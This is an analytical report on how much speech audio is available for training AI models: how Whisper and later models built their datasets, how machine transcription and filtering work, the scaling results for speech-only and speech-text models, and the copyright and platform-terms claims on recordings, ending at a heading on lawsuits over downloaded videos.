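Speech recognition models traditionally learn from recordings that people have transcribed. Transcribing is slow and expensive, so a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours, and a collection that merged seven existing datasets had only 5,140. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got around this shortage by collecting 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online, which it used to train Whisper.

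About 438,000 of those hours pair English speech with an English transcript. Another 117,000 hours are in 96 other languages, and 125,000 hours pair non-English speech with an English translation. Most languages have less than 1,000 hours.

Many of the transcripts were poor, and some came from older speech recognition programs. Earlier research had found that mixing human and machine text could harm translation systems, so Radford and colleagues tried to remove machine transcripts. They looked for signs such as text written entirely in capitals or without a single comma. They also removed near-duplicates. When a recording's language did not match its transcript, they discarded the pair unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept it as an example of translation.

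They then trained a first model and used its mistakes to find bad data. They ranked the sources by error rate and size and inspected the worst ones by hand. Many had transcripts that covered only part of the recording or were poorly aligned with it, and others had machine-generated captions that the first filters had missed.

### How machines took over the labelling

Whisper is accurate enough to write transcripts for other models. On 25 varied recordings, its error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point higher than that of professional transcribers. A service that combined people and software did best, with an error rate 1.15 points lower than Whisper's.

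To label audio by machine, developers train a teacher model on speech with reliable transcripts, then use it to transcribe recordings that have none. They filter out suspicious transcripts and train a new model on the remaining recordings together with the original data. *Google USM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label 100,000 hours of American English from YouTube. Its filter compared the number of words in each transcript with the length of the recording.

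OpenAI used the method on a much larger scale for a later version of Whisper, released in 2023. The model card for *whisper-large-v3* lists 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio, the kind used for the first Whisper, and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version. The whole set was more than seven times as large as the first Whisper's, though the weakly labelled part had grown by only about half. A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to keep machine transcripts out of its data. It probably began using them because its own model was far more accurate than the programs behind most captions on the web.

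Machines also work far faster than people. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), on a speech model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an automated pipeline that ran on 30 cloud machines and processed about 200,000 hours of audio a day. Transcribing that much would take 25,000 typists working eight hours a day, even if they could type as fast as people speak. At its daily rate, the pipeline could process Kimi-Audio's 13 million hours in 65 days. A thousand such machines could process all 1.2 billion hours of public speech in about six months, so labelling no longer limits how much speech models can train on.

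Machine transcripts contain errors made by the transcription software. OpenAI warns that Whisper, its speech recognition model, sometimes outputs text that nobody spoke. Many developers use Whisper to label or sort their recordings, so the same mistakes can end up in many training sets.

One remedy is to compare transcripts from several recognisers. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a recogniser that Alibaba trained on tens of millions of hours of audio, some of them labelled by Whisper and other recognisers. To find their model's weak points, the team looked for recordings on which three outside recognisers nearly agreed but their own gave a clearly different transcript, and used these for further training. This method cannot catch mistakes that all the recognisers share.

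### Training without transcripts

Developers can also train on recordings that have no transcripts. Zhang and colleagues first trained a model on 12 million hours of YouTube audio in more than 300 languages. They hid parts of each recording, and the model learned to predict codes that stood for the missing sound. They then trained it to transcribe speech, using a labelled set about a seventh the size of Whisper's. It matched or beat Whisper in many languages.

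Apple has trained speech models without any text. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) describes models that take the start of a conversation and generate the audio that follows. The team collected a set of public conversations called SpeechCrawl, which came to 7 million hours after filtering. They trained their largest model, with 16 billion parameters, on tens of millions of hours.

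These two methods account for most of the growth since 2022 because they let developers stop depending on the limited supply of recordings with ready-made transcripts.

### The published sets side by side

The table gives the figures as the developers reported them, so some describe raw collections and others describe what remained after filtering.

| Model or dataset | Year | Hours | Source | Labels |
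|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 2022 | 680,000 | Web | Web transcripts |
| Google USM | 2023 | 12 million | YouTube | Almost none |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2023 | 5 million | Not stated | 1 million hours weakly labelled, 4 million by machine |
| Kimi-Audio | 2025 | 13 million, unfiltered | Audiobooks, podcasts, interviews | Machine |
| MOSS-Speech | 2025 | 4 million | Podcasts and video | Machine for podcasts, none for video |
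| Fun-ASR | 2025 | Tens of millions | Many fields, including business and education | Part machine, part none |
| MiMo-Audio | 2025 | Over 100 million | Podcasts, audiobooks, news, interviews | Machine |
| SpeechCrawl, English part | 2026 | 7 million | Public conversations | None |
| Apple's largest model | 2026 | Tens of millions | Conversations | None |
| **Open datasets** | | | | |
| YODAS | 2023 | 500,000 | YouTube | Human and machine captions |
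| Emilia | 2024 | 100,000 | Online video and podcasts | Machine |
| Granary | 2025 | 1 million | Existing public collections | Machine |
| OLMoASR | 2025 | 1 million | Web | Web transcripts |

The open datasets are about a hundredth the size of Xiaomi's, and they overlap. Granary, which NVIDIA and its partners built for 25 European languages, takes some of its audio from YODAS, so adding their hours together would count some recordings twice.

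Most academic work uses even less. *The CMU-AIST submission for the ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Challenge* (2026) describes a model trained on 74,000 hours of audio, including 12,000 hours of music and 10,000 of other sounds. Nearly half of the total was a sample from YODAS. *AudioChat* (2026), which presents a model that writes and edits audio stories, used 100,000 hours of English speech. Each of these datasets is about a thousandth the size of Xiaomi's.

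### What filtering removes

*MOSS-Speech* reports collecting about 9 million hours of audio from the internet. A voice-detection program then removed the music, noise and silence, which left about 4 million hours.

The developers divided the remainder by source. Podcasts supplied 1.5 million hours of speech with text, since their sound is usually clear enough for a speech recogniser to transcribe fairly reliably. The 2.3 million hours from videos were noisier, and the developers used them without transcripts. The final set also contains 142,000 hours of synthetic speech. The real recordings total 3.8 million hours, 42 percent of what the developers had collected.

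Broadcast archives lose a similar share, partly because stations rerun programs. *Pantagruel* (2026), which describes a family of French text and speech models, drew on 473,000 hours from the national audiovisual archive. The recordings came from 113 television and radio channels and dated from 1940 to 2022. The developers used audio fingerprints to remove repeated material and anything that also appeared in standard tests, which cut the collection by a third. They estimated that three quarters of the audio in their final sample was speech. If that share holds for the rest, the collection contained about 240,000 hours of distinct speech, half its nominal size.

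Filters sometimes remove good speech. For one set of experiments, Ramapuram and colleagues kept only SpeechCrawl recordings longer than five minutes in which at least 99 percent of the speech was English, which left 7 million hours. About 60 percent of SpeechCrawl was English before filtering, so the full collection must have held at least 12 million hours.

Filtering for quality removes more hours. Alibaba used 10 million hours of cheaply labelled speech in one stage of training Fun-ASR, but only 3 million hours in a later stage that required high-quality data.

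Not all of these yields apply to the estimate of 1.2 billion hours, which already excludes videos without useful speech. But if only half of those hours were distinct and good enough to use, the supply would be 600 million hours, and MiMo-Audio's training data would equal a sixth of it.

### Whether MiMo-Audio's hours are unique

A model can hear the same recording several times during training, so the hours it processes may far exceed the hours in the dataset. Radford and colleagues made between two and three passes over their 680,000 hours of audio. They made 2.5 times as many passes for an improved version, large-v2, which therefore processed between 3.4 and 5.1 million hours, counting repeats.

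A single project can therefore report very different totals. MOSS-Speech collected 9 million hours and kept 4 million. The model trained on these once in the first stage and twice in the second, for a total of about 12 million hours.

| Model | Hours collected | Hours kept | Hours processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, first version | Not stated | 680,000 | 1.4 to 2 million |
| Whisper large-v3 | Not stated | 5 million | 10 million |
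| MOSS-Speech | 9 million | 4 million | 12 million |
| MiMo-Audio | "Hundreds of millions" | Not stated | About 170 million |

Xiaomi does not make clear which of these its 100 million hours are. The last figure in the table is the sum of 62 million hours from the first training stage, which used 1.4 trillion speech tokens, and 107 million from the second. Xiaomi does not say how many of these hours were repeats.

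There is some reason to think that most of the 107 million hours in the second stage were distinct. If Xiaomi filtered out the same share of its audio as the MOSS-Speech team did, it would have needed about 240 million hours of raw audio to keep 107 million. That fits its description of "hundreds of millions of hours".

However, six kinds of training task in the second stage involved audio, and one recording can serve several of them. A clip with a transcript can teach a model both to turn speech into text and to turn text into speech. AudioChat used the same 100,000 hours for both tasks. It also turned 6 million machine-generated stories into 13,300 hours of training data for storytelling and 26,600 hours for editing. If Xiaomi used each recording twice on average, the second stage contained only about 53 million distinct hours.

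It is therefore safest to treat 100 million hours as the amount of filtered audio in one training stage, with an unknown amount of repetition. The number of distinct hours may be half that, or more than 100 million if the two stages used different recordings.

### How much of the public supply this is

Even with this uncertainty, 100 million hours is a lot of speech. It equals the high estimate for all the world's podcast episodes and is 1.5 times the low estimate. But podcasts are only one of Xiaomi's sources. If it collected at least 200 million hours before filtering, it had more than the estimated 133 to 166 million hours in podcasts, radio archives and television archives combined. Much of the audio probably came from online video, unless the collection contained many duplicates.

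One hundred million hours is 4 to 9 percent of the 1.1 to 2.5 billion hours of public speech projected for late 2026. The largest openly documented text sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, or 3 to 5 percent of the effective stock of text. The largest speech sets may therefore already use as large a share of their supply as text sets do, although they contain far fewer words. Transcripts of 100 million hours would come to about 1.1 trillion tokens.

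The worldwide count of public speech leaves out Chinese video platforms such as Douyin. Kimi-Audio, MOSS-Speech, Fun-ASR and MiMo-Audio all come from China, and their developers may have collected many recordings from uncounted services. If so, the percentages overstate how much of the supply they have used.

Different developers' sets cannot be added together either, because many draw on the same popular podcasts and videos. Even if they shared no recordings, and "tens of millions" meant 50 million for both Alibaba and Apple, the developers' sets in the table would total only about 240 million hours, a fifth of Educating Silicon's estimate.

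### How fast the sets are growing

The growth rate depends heavily on where one starts. Whisper's paper appeared in December 2022 and MiMo-Audio's in December 2025, and the second figure is 147 times the first. That works out at 5.3-fold growth a year. At this pace, the time needed to get from 100 million to 1.2 billion hours is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1{,}200 / 100)}{\ln 5.3} \approx 1.5\ \text{years}$$

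Even if there were 2.5 billion hours of public speech, the supply would last just under two years.

But Whisper's training set was the largest only among those with transcripts. Other researchers had already trained on 1 million hours without transcripts in 2021, as Radford and colleagues mention, and Google reached 12 million in March 2023, three months after Whisper's paper. MiMo-Audio relies on machine labels, so the earlier sets without human transcripts are a fairer comparison for it than Whisper's.

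| Starting point | Growth a year up to MiMo-Audio | Years from 100 million to 1.2 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, 680,000 hours, 2022 | 5.3-fold | 1.5 |
| Untranscribed speech, 1 million hours, 2021 | 3.2-fold | 2.2 |
| Google USM, 12 million hours, 2023 | 2.2-fold | 3.2 |

Starting from Google's set moves the date from mid-2027 to early 2029, which is still soon. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues called untranscribed speech "practically unlimited", which was reasonable when the largest set used about 1 percent of it.

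All three growth rates also depend on one company's figure for MiMo-Audio. Without it, the largest 2025 set in the table would be Fun-ASR's, at tens of millions of hours. If that means 30 million, the largest sets grew only about 1.4-fold a year after Google USM, and at that rate the public supply would last another decade.

The sets from 2026 also don't continue the steepest trend. If sets had grown 5.3-fold a year, one would have reached about 530 million hours by the end of 2026, but Apple reports tens of millions. It would also be hard to assemble 530 million hours without YouTube, because all the other public sources together held at most about 500 million in the 2024 count.

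Developers may also decide that they do not need so much. Radford and colleagues trained the same medium-sized model on different amounts of Whisper's data and measured how many words it got wrong:

| Hours of training audio | English errors | Errors in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 but lowered the English error rate by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues thought that larger models or longer training might have improved results on the full dataset, but also that adding data might soon stop helping. Whisper large-v3, trained on about seven times as much data as large-v2, later made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors. Extra recordings may be more useful to companies that want a model to converse or imitate voices than to those that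 only want accurate transcripts.

### What developers do not disclose

Many of the most widely used models have no published total. In *CONVEXLLM*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their speech model with ten others whose weights are freely available and looked up how much audio each had trained on. They found no total for three, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. For a fourth, MiniCPM-o 4.5 from 2026, the developers said only "millions of hours".

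Some developers report training data in tokens instead of hours. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates speech in about 80 languages and was pretrained on several hundred billion tokens. That total includes both transcribed speech and ordinary text, so it cannot be converted into hours of audio.

A model can also benefit from audio that its developers do not count. Hsu and colleagues adapted their model with at most 271,000 hours, but the part that processes sound came from Whisper large-v3, which had already trained on 5 million hours. The resulting model scored 75.4 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken dialogue, above Kimi-Audio (70.3) and MiMo-Audio (67.0). On the listening test MMAU, it averaged 62.5 percent, below Kimi-Audio (66.2) and MiMo-Audio (76.6). Developers who reuse such components can build capable models without collecting tens of millions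 of hours themselves, which is another reason the largest training sets are a poor guide to the typical one.

The biggest gap in the published figures is for the leading American laboratories. OpenAI published training hours for Whisper, but not for the models behind ChatGPT's voice mode. Google published them for its 2023 speech recogniser, but not for Gemini. Either company could have trained its newer models on more speech than Xiaomi used, or on much less speech of better quality.

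Google has the easiest access, because it owns YouTube, where users upload about 720,000 hours of video every day. If half of that is speech, Google could match Xiaomi's total of 100 million hours with about nine months of new uploads.

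## How much a language model learns from an hour of audio

More recordings would relieve a shortage of text only if models can learn language from sound about as well as they do from writing. In experiments so far, models trained on speech alone have needed far more data and computation than text models to improve as much at grammar and common sense. When developers train a model on speech and text together, most of the improvement is in how well it handles speech.

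### The gap between speech-only and text models

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, measured how far speech-only models lag behind text models as both grow. They trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on 160,000 hours of English audio, including 72,000 hours of short stories converted to audio with a speech synthesiser. A program called HuBERT turned each hour of audio into about 68,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of only 500. Such coarse tokens keep most of the words but little of the speaker's voice, which should make language easier to learn.

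In each of three tests, a model judged which of two recordings was more likely. The grammar test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Story Cloze gave four sentences of an everyday story and two possible endings, one of which made sense. Topic Cloze was easier because the wrong ending came from a different story. Guessing scores 50 percent on all three. Cuervo and Marxer used Pythia, a family of text models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for comparison.

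| Test | Best speech model | Largest Pythia model | Exponent for text | Exponent for speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 61.3% | 80.0% | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Topic Cloze | 78.0% | 97.5% | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Story Cloze | 56.7% | 76.2% | 0.046 | 0.017 |

The scores alone are an unfair comparison, because the largest Pythia model has eight times as many parameters. The exponents are more informative. They come from fitting each test score $Q$ to the computation $C$ used in training:

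$$Q \propto C^{\gamma}$$

A speech model needs $k^{\gamma_{\text{text}}/\gamma_{\text{speech}}}$ times the computation to match the proportional gain a text model gets from $k$ times the computation. For grammar, the ratio of the exponents is 3.14, so a tenfold increase for text corresponds to about a 1,400-fold increase for speech. The figure is about 500-fold for Story Cloze and 36-fold for Topic Cloze. Hence Cuervo and Marxer say that linguistic skill grows "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" in speech models.

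Cuervo and Marxer consider their extrapolations optimistic about speech, partly because scores level off as they approach their maximum. Pythia was also trained on more data than is optimal for its size, so text models with a better balance of size and data would widen the gap between text and speech. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple note that Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every scale. This usually hurts the performance of larger runs, so the extrapolations may instead overestimate the computation that speech needs.

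### Matching a gain from text with audio

In these experiments, the best amount of data grew roughly with the square root of computation for both speech and text, so the same ratio of exponents applies to data. Suppose a speech-only model has already trained on 160,000 hours of audio, and its developer wants the proportional gain that a text model would get from more text. The table shows the total hours of audio the speech model would need.

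| Increase in text | Hours to match it in grammar | In Story Cloze | In Topic Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 million | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
| Tenfold | 220 million | 80 million | 5.8 million |

Training on ten times as much text would raise a grammar score from 60 percent to about 81 percent. The same improvement from audio would take 220 million hours. That is about twice the amount of audio Xiaomi reports for MiMo-Audio, and 9 to 20 percent of the public speech projected for late 2026.

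Learning grammar from sound takes nearly 140 times as many recordings as learning it from their transcripts. The transcripts of the original 160,000 hours contain about 1.8 billion tokens, so transcribing 1.6 million hours of speech would supply ten times as much text.

The calculation extends the fitted curves far beyond the largest experiment. It covers only models trained without text and leaves out anything a model learns about voices. But it suggests that audio tokens are a poor substitute for text tokens when the goal is to learn language.

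### SODA and the cost of keeping the sound

Most developers now train on text as well as speech. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models with Interleaved Semantic, Acoustic, and Text Tokens* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes SODA, a family of models trained this way, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The neural codec Mimi cuts each second of sound into 12.5 frames and gives each frame eight codes, which makes 100 audio tokens a second. The first code in each frame mainly captures what someone says, and the other seven capture how it sounds.

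The training data alternates between utterances and their transcripts, and each recording appears in both orders. The model learns to read aloud when the transcript comes first and to transcribe when the audio comes first.

Before building the final models, the team trained 64 others at seven levels of computation. At each level, they tried small models with a lot of data and larger models with less, then looked for the size that predicted best. The best model size $N$ and number of tokens $D$ followed

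$$N \propto C^{0.367}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.579}$$

When training computation grows tenfold, the best model size for audio grows 2.3-fold and the best dataset size grows 3.8-fold. Under the usual rule for text, both grow about 3.2-fold. Manakul and colleagues think audio needs more data because each audio token holds less information than a text token. They project that the best ratio of data to model size rises from 13 tokens per parameter at 10<sup>20</sup> operations to 58 at 10<sup>23</sup>.

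The final models each trained on 500 billion tokens, drawn from about 305,000 hours of English speech repeated roughly four times. Web text made up 5 percent of the mixture.

| SODA model | Words wrong in transcription | HellaSwag, written | Spoken grammar | Acoustic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 28.1% | 28.7% | 50.1% | 70.0% |
| 600 million | 10.2% | 35.8% | 51.2% | 70.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 7.0% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
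| 4 billion | 5.0% | 52.6% | 52.4% | 70.4% |

Larger models transcribed much better, but even the largest did little better than guessing on spoken grammar. The steepest improvement was on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. The audio may not explain this improvement, because the models were also trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text, nearly twice as much as all the transcripts used in training, counting repeats. Without a matching model trained on the text alone, it is impossible to tell from these scores whether the audio helped.

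In a smaller experiment, including more acoustic detail lowered scores on spoken grammar but raised them on acoustic knowledge. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. A model that received only the first code of each frame scored 58.6 percent on spoken grammar and 67.3 percent on acoustic knowledge. One that received all eight codes scored 50.9 percent on grammar and 70.1 percent on acoustic knowledge.

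Thirty billion tokens cover about 670,000 hours of speech, including repeats, at 12.5 tokens a second, but only about 83,000 hours at 100 tokens a second. The higher rate was worse for learning language.

Manakul and colleagues also compared models trained from scratch with models that started from Qwen3, a text model from Alibaba. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained from scratch got 7.0 percent of words wrong in transcription, compared with 17.3 percent for the one that started from Qwen3. Training from scratch also went more smoothly. The researchers therefore recommend it for general audio skills.

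On tests of text knowledge, however, the model that started from text did better. It finished at 47.1 percent on HellaSwag, against 44.5 percent for the other model, and at 79.2 percent against 74.7 percent on telling real written words from invented ones. The other model never caught up, so training on 500 billion tokens of mostly audio did not replace what Qwen3 had learned from text.

Audio pretraining helped much more with a task that needs sound: translating speech while keeping the speaker's voice. A model adapted from SODA scored 13.5 for Spanish on a measure of overlap with reference translations. One adapted from the text model scored 3.0, slightly worse than one trained from scratch.

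### Apple's diffusion models

Converting sound into codes from a fixed list might be part of the problem. Ramapuram and colleagues tried to avoid this step by using continuous diffusion. They represented each second of sound as 80 snapshots, each recording the strength of 80 frequency bands. They added random noise to recordings and trained the model to remove it. To generate speech, the model starts with noise and removes it in steps. In the scaling experiments, the models received ten seconds of a conversation and had to produce the next thirty.

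The team trained models at ten levels of computation, from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and fitted the error $L$ with

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and $\gamma$ only adjusts the shape of the curve. The fit was close, so error fell predictably as model size and data increased, as it does for text models.

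The team also measured how language-like the output was, because a model with low error can still produce speech that makes no sense. They used software to identify the speech sounds, counted how often each sequence of one to five sounds occurred, and compared the counts with those from real conversations. The match improved steadily with more computation, whereas most measures of sound quality reached the level of real recordings early on.

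A sequence of five speech sounds is only a short word or two, so the measure does not test whether a conversation stays coherent. The researchers checked for coherence in their 16-billion-parameter model, which could use five minutes of context. The model produced lively, expressive speech by several speakers in several languages, but it did not stay coherent for long.

This larger model also received features from Whisper, which had learned from transcripts, so it was not a clean test of the scaling law. Its error of 0.0047 was below the supposed floor of 0.0055, so the floor depended on the original design and did not limit what a model could learn from the recordings. Better designs may therefore get more from the same audio.

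Apple's researchers still concluded that scaling speech-only models further is impractical with current computation and data, unless someone finds a better way to represent sound or train the models. They suggest combining speech with text as an alternative. Because the team has more conversational audio than almost any other, its conclusion is strong evidence that speech models need more than additional recordings.

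### How much audio a larger run can use

The studies disagree about whether extra computation should go into more audio or a larger model. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, and found that extra computation for audio is better used for a larger model. Apple's fitted exponents also favour larger models, but Manakul and colleagues found the opposite for SODA.

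| Study | Units of sound a second | Growth in model for tenfold computation | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer | 25 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Manakul and colleagues | 100 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 40 | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Ramapuram and colleagues | 80 | 3.9 times | 2.6 times |

Over a millionfold increase in computation, SODA's law calls for about 16 times as much growth in data as the law from Khandelwal and colleagues. The studies used different kinds of model, recordings and codecs, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters most. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their models needed less data partly because their recordings were cleaner and partly because each token passed through only some of the model's parameters.

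The balance between model size and amount of audio may matter less at large scale. Ramapuram and colleagues found that the range of model and data sizes that gave close to the lowest error widened about a hundredfold over their experiments. If so, a developer short of recordings could use a larger model and less audio with little increase in error.

Repeating audio is another way to extend a limited supply. In the experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues, a second pass over the same recordings was worth about 76 percent as much as new data. The third was worth 43 percent and the fifth 14 percent, and no number of passes was worth more than a single pass over 2.76 times as much audio. Cuervo and Marxer had found that repeated speech kept its value longer than repeated text. The models Khandelwal and colleagues used may memorise sooner because they use only some of their parameters on each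 token, and such models seem to overfit faster.

### What speech gains from text

Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, found that a speech model needs much less compute to learn language if it starts as a trained text model. They took text models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained them on speech, text and interleaved sequences, which switch between the two. A sentence might begin as text, continue as audio for about ten words and then return to text.

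Their largest model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens. It scored 88.3 percent on Topic Cloze and 66.7 percent on Story Cloze, about ten points above Cuervo and Marxer's best model, which had processed 82 billion tokens. But it did slightly worse on grammar. Some of the gain on stories came from a familiar voice, since the same synthesiser produced the test audio and part of the training data. With other voices, the Story Cloze score was 60.3 percent.

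Maimon and colleagues describe the earlier gap as speech models needing about three times as much data as text models. That understates the gap, because 3.14 is an exponent, not a multiple. But they are right that the forecast for speech-only models is too pessimistic for models like theirs. However, their measure of the improvement leaves out the computation used in the original training on text, which gave the models much of their language ability.

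Training on speech did not, in turn, improve the models' performance on text. The team tested five of their models on written versions of the two story tests and compared the scores with those of the text models they had started from. Nine of the ten scores fell. The tenth rose from 95.9 to 96.3 percent, a difference too small to mean much.

### Whether speech improves text

An earlier study at Meta had given some reason to expect a benefit in both directions. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models on pairs of data types, such as speech and text, with half of the tokens from each. They modelled the error of the combined model as

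$$L_{\text{both}} = \frac{L_{\text{speech}} + L_{\text{text}}}{2} - S + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term is the average error of two separate models. $S$ is the reduction in error from learning both together, and the last two terms are the error added because speech and text compete for the same model and training. This added error shrinks as the model and the data grow. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the reduction would exceed the added error at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and its error was lower than the average of the separate models.

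The team judged success by the average over speech and text, so a large gain on speech could hide a small loss on text. They also didn't test whether the model got better at answering written questions. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the benefit is a constant in the formula. For any pair where that constant is positive, the benefit must therefore exceed the penalties at some scale, because the penalties shrink towards zero.

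Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect in each direction separately. They expressed the influence of audio on text as a change in the effective amount of text:

$$D_{\text{effective}} = D_{\text{text}} \times e^{vh}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the training mixture that is audio, and $v$ is positive if audio helps. When they refitted the law several times, leaving out one model size each time, $v$ averaged 0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.37. They therefore call audio "inert" with respect to text. If a tenth of the mixture is audio, the average $v$ is equivalent to having 1 percent more text, and the range within one standard deviation runs from a 3 percent loss to a 5 percent gain. Even a 5 percent gain would not make up for removing a tenth of the text to make room for the audio.

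Training on audio may also reduce the model's capacity for text. In the same fit, when a tenth of the training tokens came from other media, the model had about 4 or 5 percent fewer effective parameters for text. The study used a single figure for images and audio combined, so images may account for most of this reduction. No run included more than 25 billion tokens of audio, or about 170,000 hours, so a benefit that appears only with tens of millions of hours would not have shown up.

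Tests of written knowledge are less reassuring than these measurements of error. *MOSS-Speech* reports that its underlying text model, Qwen3-8B, scored 76.6 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The score fell to 61.0 percent after the team added speech in the most direct way.

The team reduced the damage by giving speech and text separate final layers and by freezing the text model during the early training of the new speech parts. The best version scored 68.8 percent, almost eight points below the original. Some of this loss may have come from further training on text that was different from Alibaba's. An earlier speech-text model, SpiritLM, fell from 45.3 to 36.9 percent on the same test, and Xiaomi also reported a small loss for MiMo-Audio.

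None of these studies shows that adding speech improves a large model's performance on text. Aghajanyan and colleagues come closest, but the average they measured includes speech. Judging by the tests so far, adding audio will, at best, do little harm to a model's performance on text.

### Turning text into speech

The MOSS-Speech team made up for the thin content of ordinary talk with synthetic speech, generated from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and a similar collection in Chinese. The synthetic speech came to 142,000 hours, 9 percent of the audio they interleaved with text. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is equivalent to only about 1.6 billion tokens of text. The team evidently thought it worth making even so, which suggests that existing recordings are not a rich source of knowledge.

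Other experiments suggest they were right. Cuervo and Marxer trained models on equal numbers of tokens from audiobooks and from synthesised short stories. The models trained on the stories did better on Story Cloze and Topic Cloze at every model size, even when the test used different voices. Length may be part of the reason. The models could take in only about a dozen sentences at a time, which is enough for a whole synthetic story but not for an audiobook plot that runs for hours.

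Synthetic speech seems to work best alongside real recordings. Maimon and colleagues trained three versions of a small model and tested them on Topic Cloze with several voices. The version trained on real speech scored 78.9 percent, the one trained on synthetic speech 72.4 percent and the one trained on both 81.7 percent. The synthetic data had only one speaker, and the model trained only on that data did well on that voice but poorly on others. Training on both combined the variety of voices in the real recordings with the clearer content of the synthetic stories.

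Synthesising speech from text can reduce the amount of recorded speech that a voice assistant needs, but it cannot ease a shortage of text, because every synthesised sentence starts as writing. The conversion also loses some of that writing. To train MOSS-Speech as an assistant, its developers converted about 1.5 million written questions and answers into speech. They had to reword formulas and tables to be read aloud, shorten long answers, and discard material that made no sense when spoken, such as long passages of code.

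## Who is allowed to use the recordings

Developers still want real recordings because synthetic speech lacks the same variety of voices. But more people usually have legal claims to a recording than to a page of text. The author of a blog post normally owns the copyright, and few other people have rights to it. A podcast episode may have a host, a guest, a producer and a composer, and it reaches listeners through a platform with its own rules. Any of these people, or the platform, might have grounds to object when a company trains a model on the episode.

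### The claims on one recording

An audiobook's author usually owns the copyright in the words, and the publisher owns a separate copyright in the recording. The narrator may own neither copyright, but many American states let people stop a company from exploiting their recognisable voice for profit. A few, including Illinois, also regulate biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify a person. If a developer took the audiobook from a video site, the site can object that the developer broke its terms of use, and the copyright owners may object that the developer bypassed a digital lock.

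US copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sound of an old one, so the copyright in a narrator's recording does not stop a model from generating speech in a similar voice. Speakers have to rely on laws about voices, biometrics and privacy instead.

A developer who transcribes a recording and discards the sound avoids some of these claims.

| Claim | Who usually holds it | Does it still apply if the developer keeps only a transcript? |
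|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the words | Writer or speaker | Yes |
| Copyright in the recording and any music | Producer, publisher or record company | Only to the copy made for transcription |
| Ban on bypassing access controls | Copyright owner | Yes, if the developer bypassed one to get the audio |
| Platform's terms of use | Platform | Yes |
| Commercial use of a voice | Speaker | Mostly no |
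| Biometric data | Speaker | Perhaps, if software made a profile of the voice |
| Privacy | Anyone who speaks or whom others discuss | Yes |

A web page usually raises legal questions only about privacy, the site's terms and copyright in the words. A transcript of a recording is in nearly the same legal position, but transcribing the recording does not change how the developer obtained it.

### YouTube's terms and Google's licence

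How developers obtain recordings matters most on YouTube, which holds nearly three quarters of the public speech in the 2024 count. Its terms of service require users to get permission before downloading videos or collecting them with automated tools. In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that downloading transcripts or pieces of video to train a model would clearly violate those terms. Two days later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed YouTube videos.

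Google, which owns YouTube, is in a different position because people who upload videos grant YouTube a broad, free licence to reproduce and adapt them for the service and for the business of YouTube and its affiliates. The uploaders keep their copyright. Google told the New York Times in 2024 that it had trained its models on some YouTube content, which it said its agreements with creators allowed. In June 2025 it confirmed to CNBC that these models included Gemini and the video generator Veo 3.

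Google has also relied on the uploaders' licence in a 2026 lawsuit over Lyria, its music-generating model. A ruling in Google's favour on this point would matter well beyond music, because the licence covers lectures and sermons on the same terms as songs.

One weakness of the licence is that uploaders can only license what they own. About 5 percent of the videos in the hand-checked YouTube sample were plainly someone else's work. A podcaster who uploads an interview may also have no right to license the guest's voice for a speech generator.

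Outside companies have more limited access. Since December 2024, YouTube creators have been able to let other companies train on their videos by changing a setting that is off by default. YouTube said that its ban on unauthorised scraping would stay in place.

### The suits over downloaded videos

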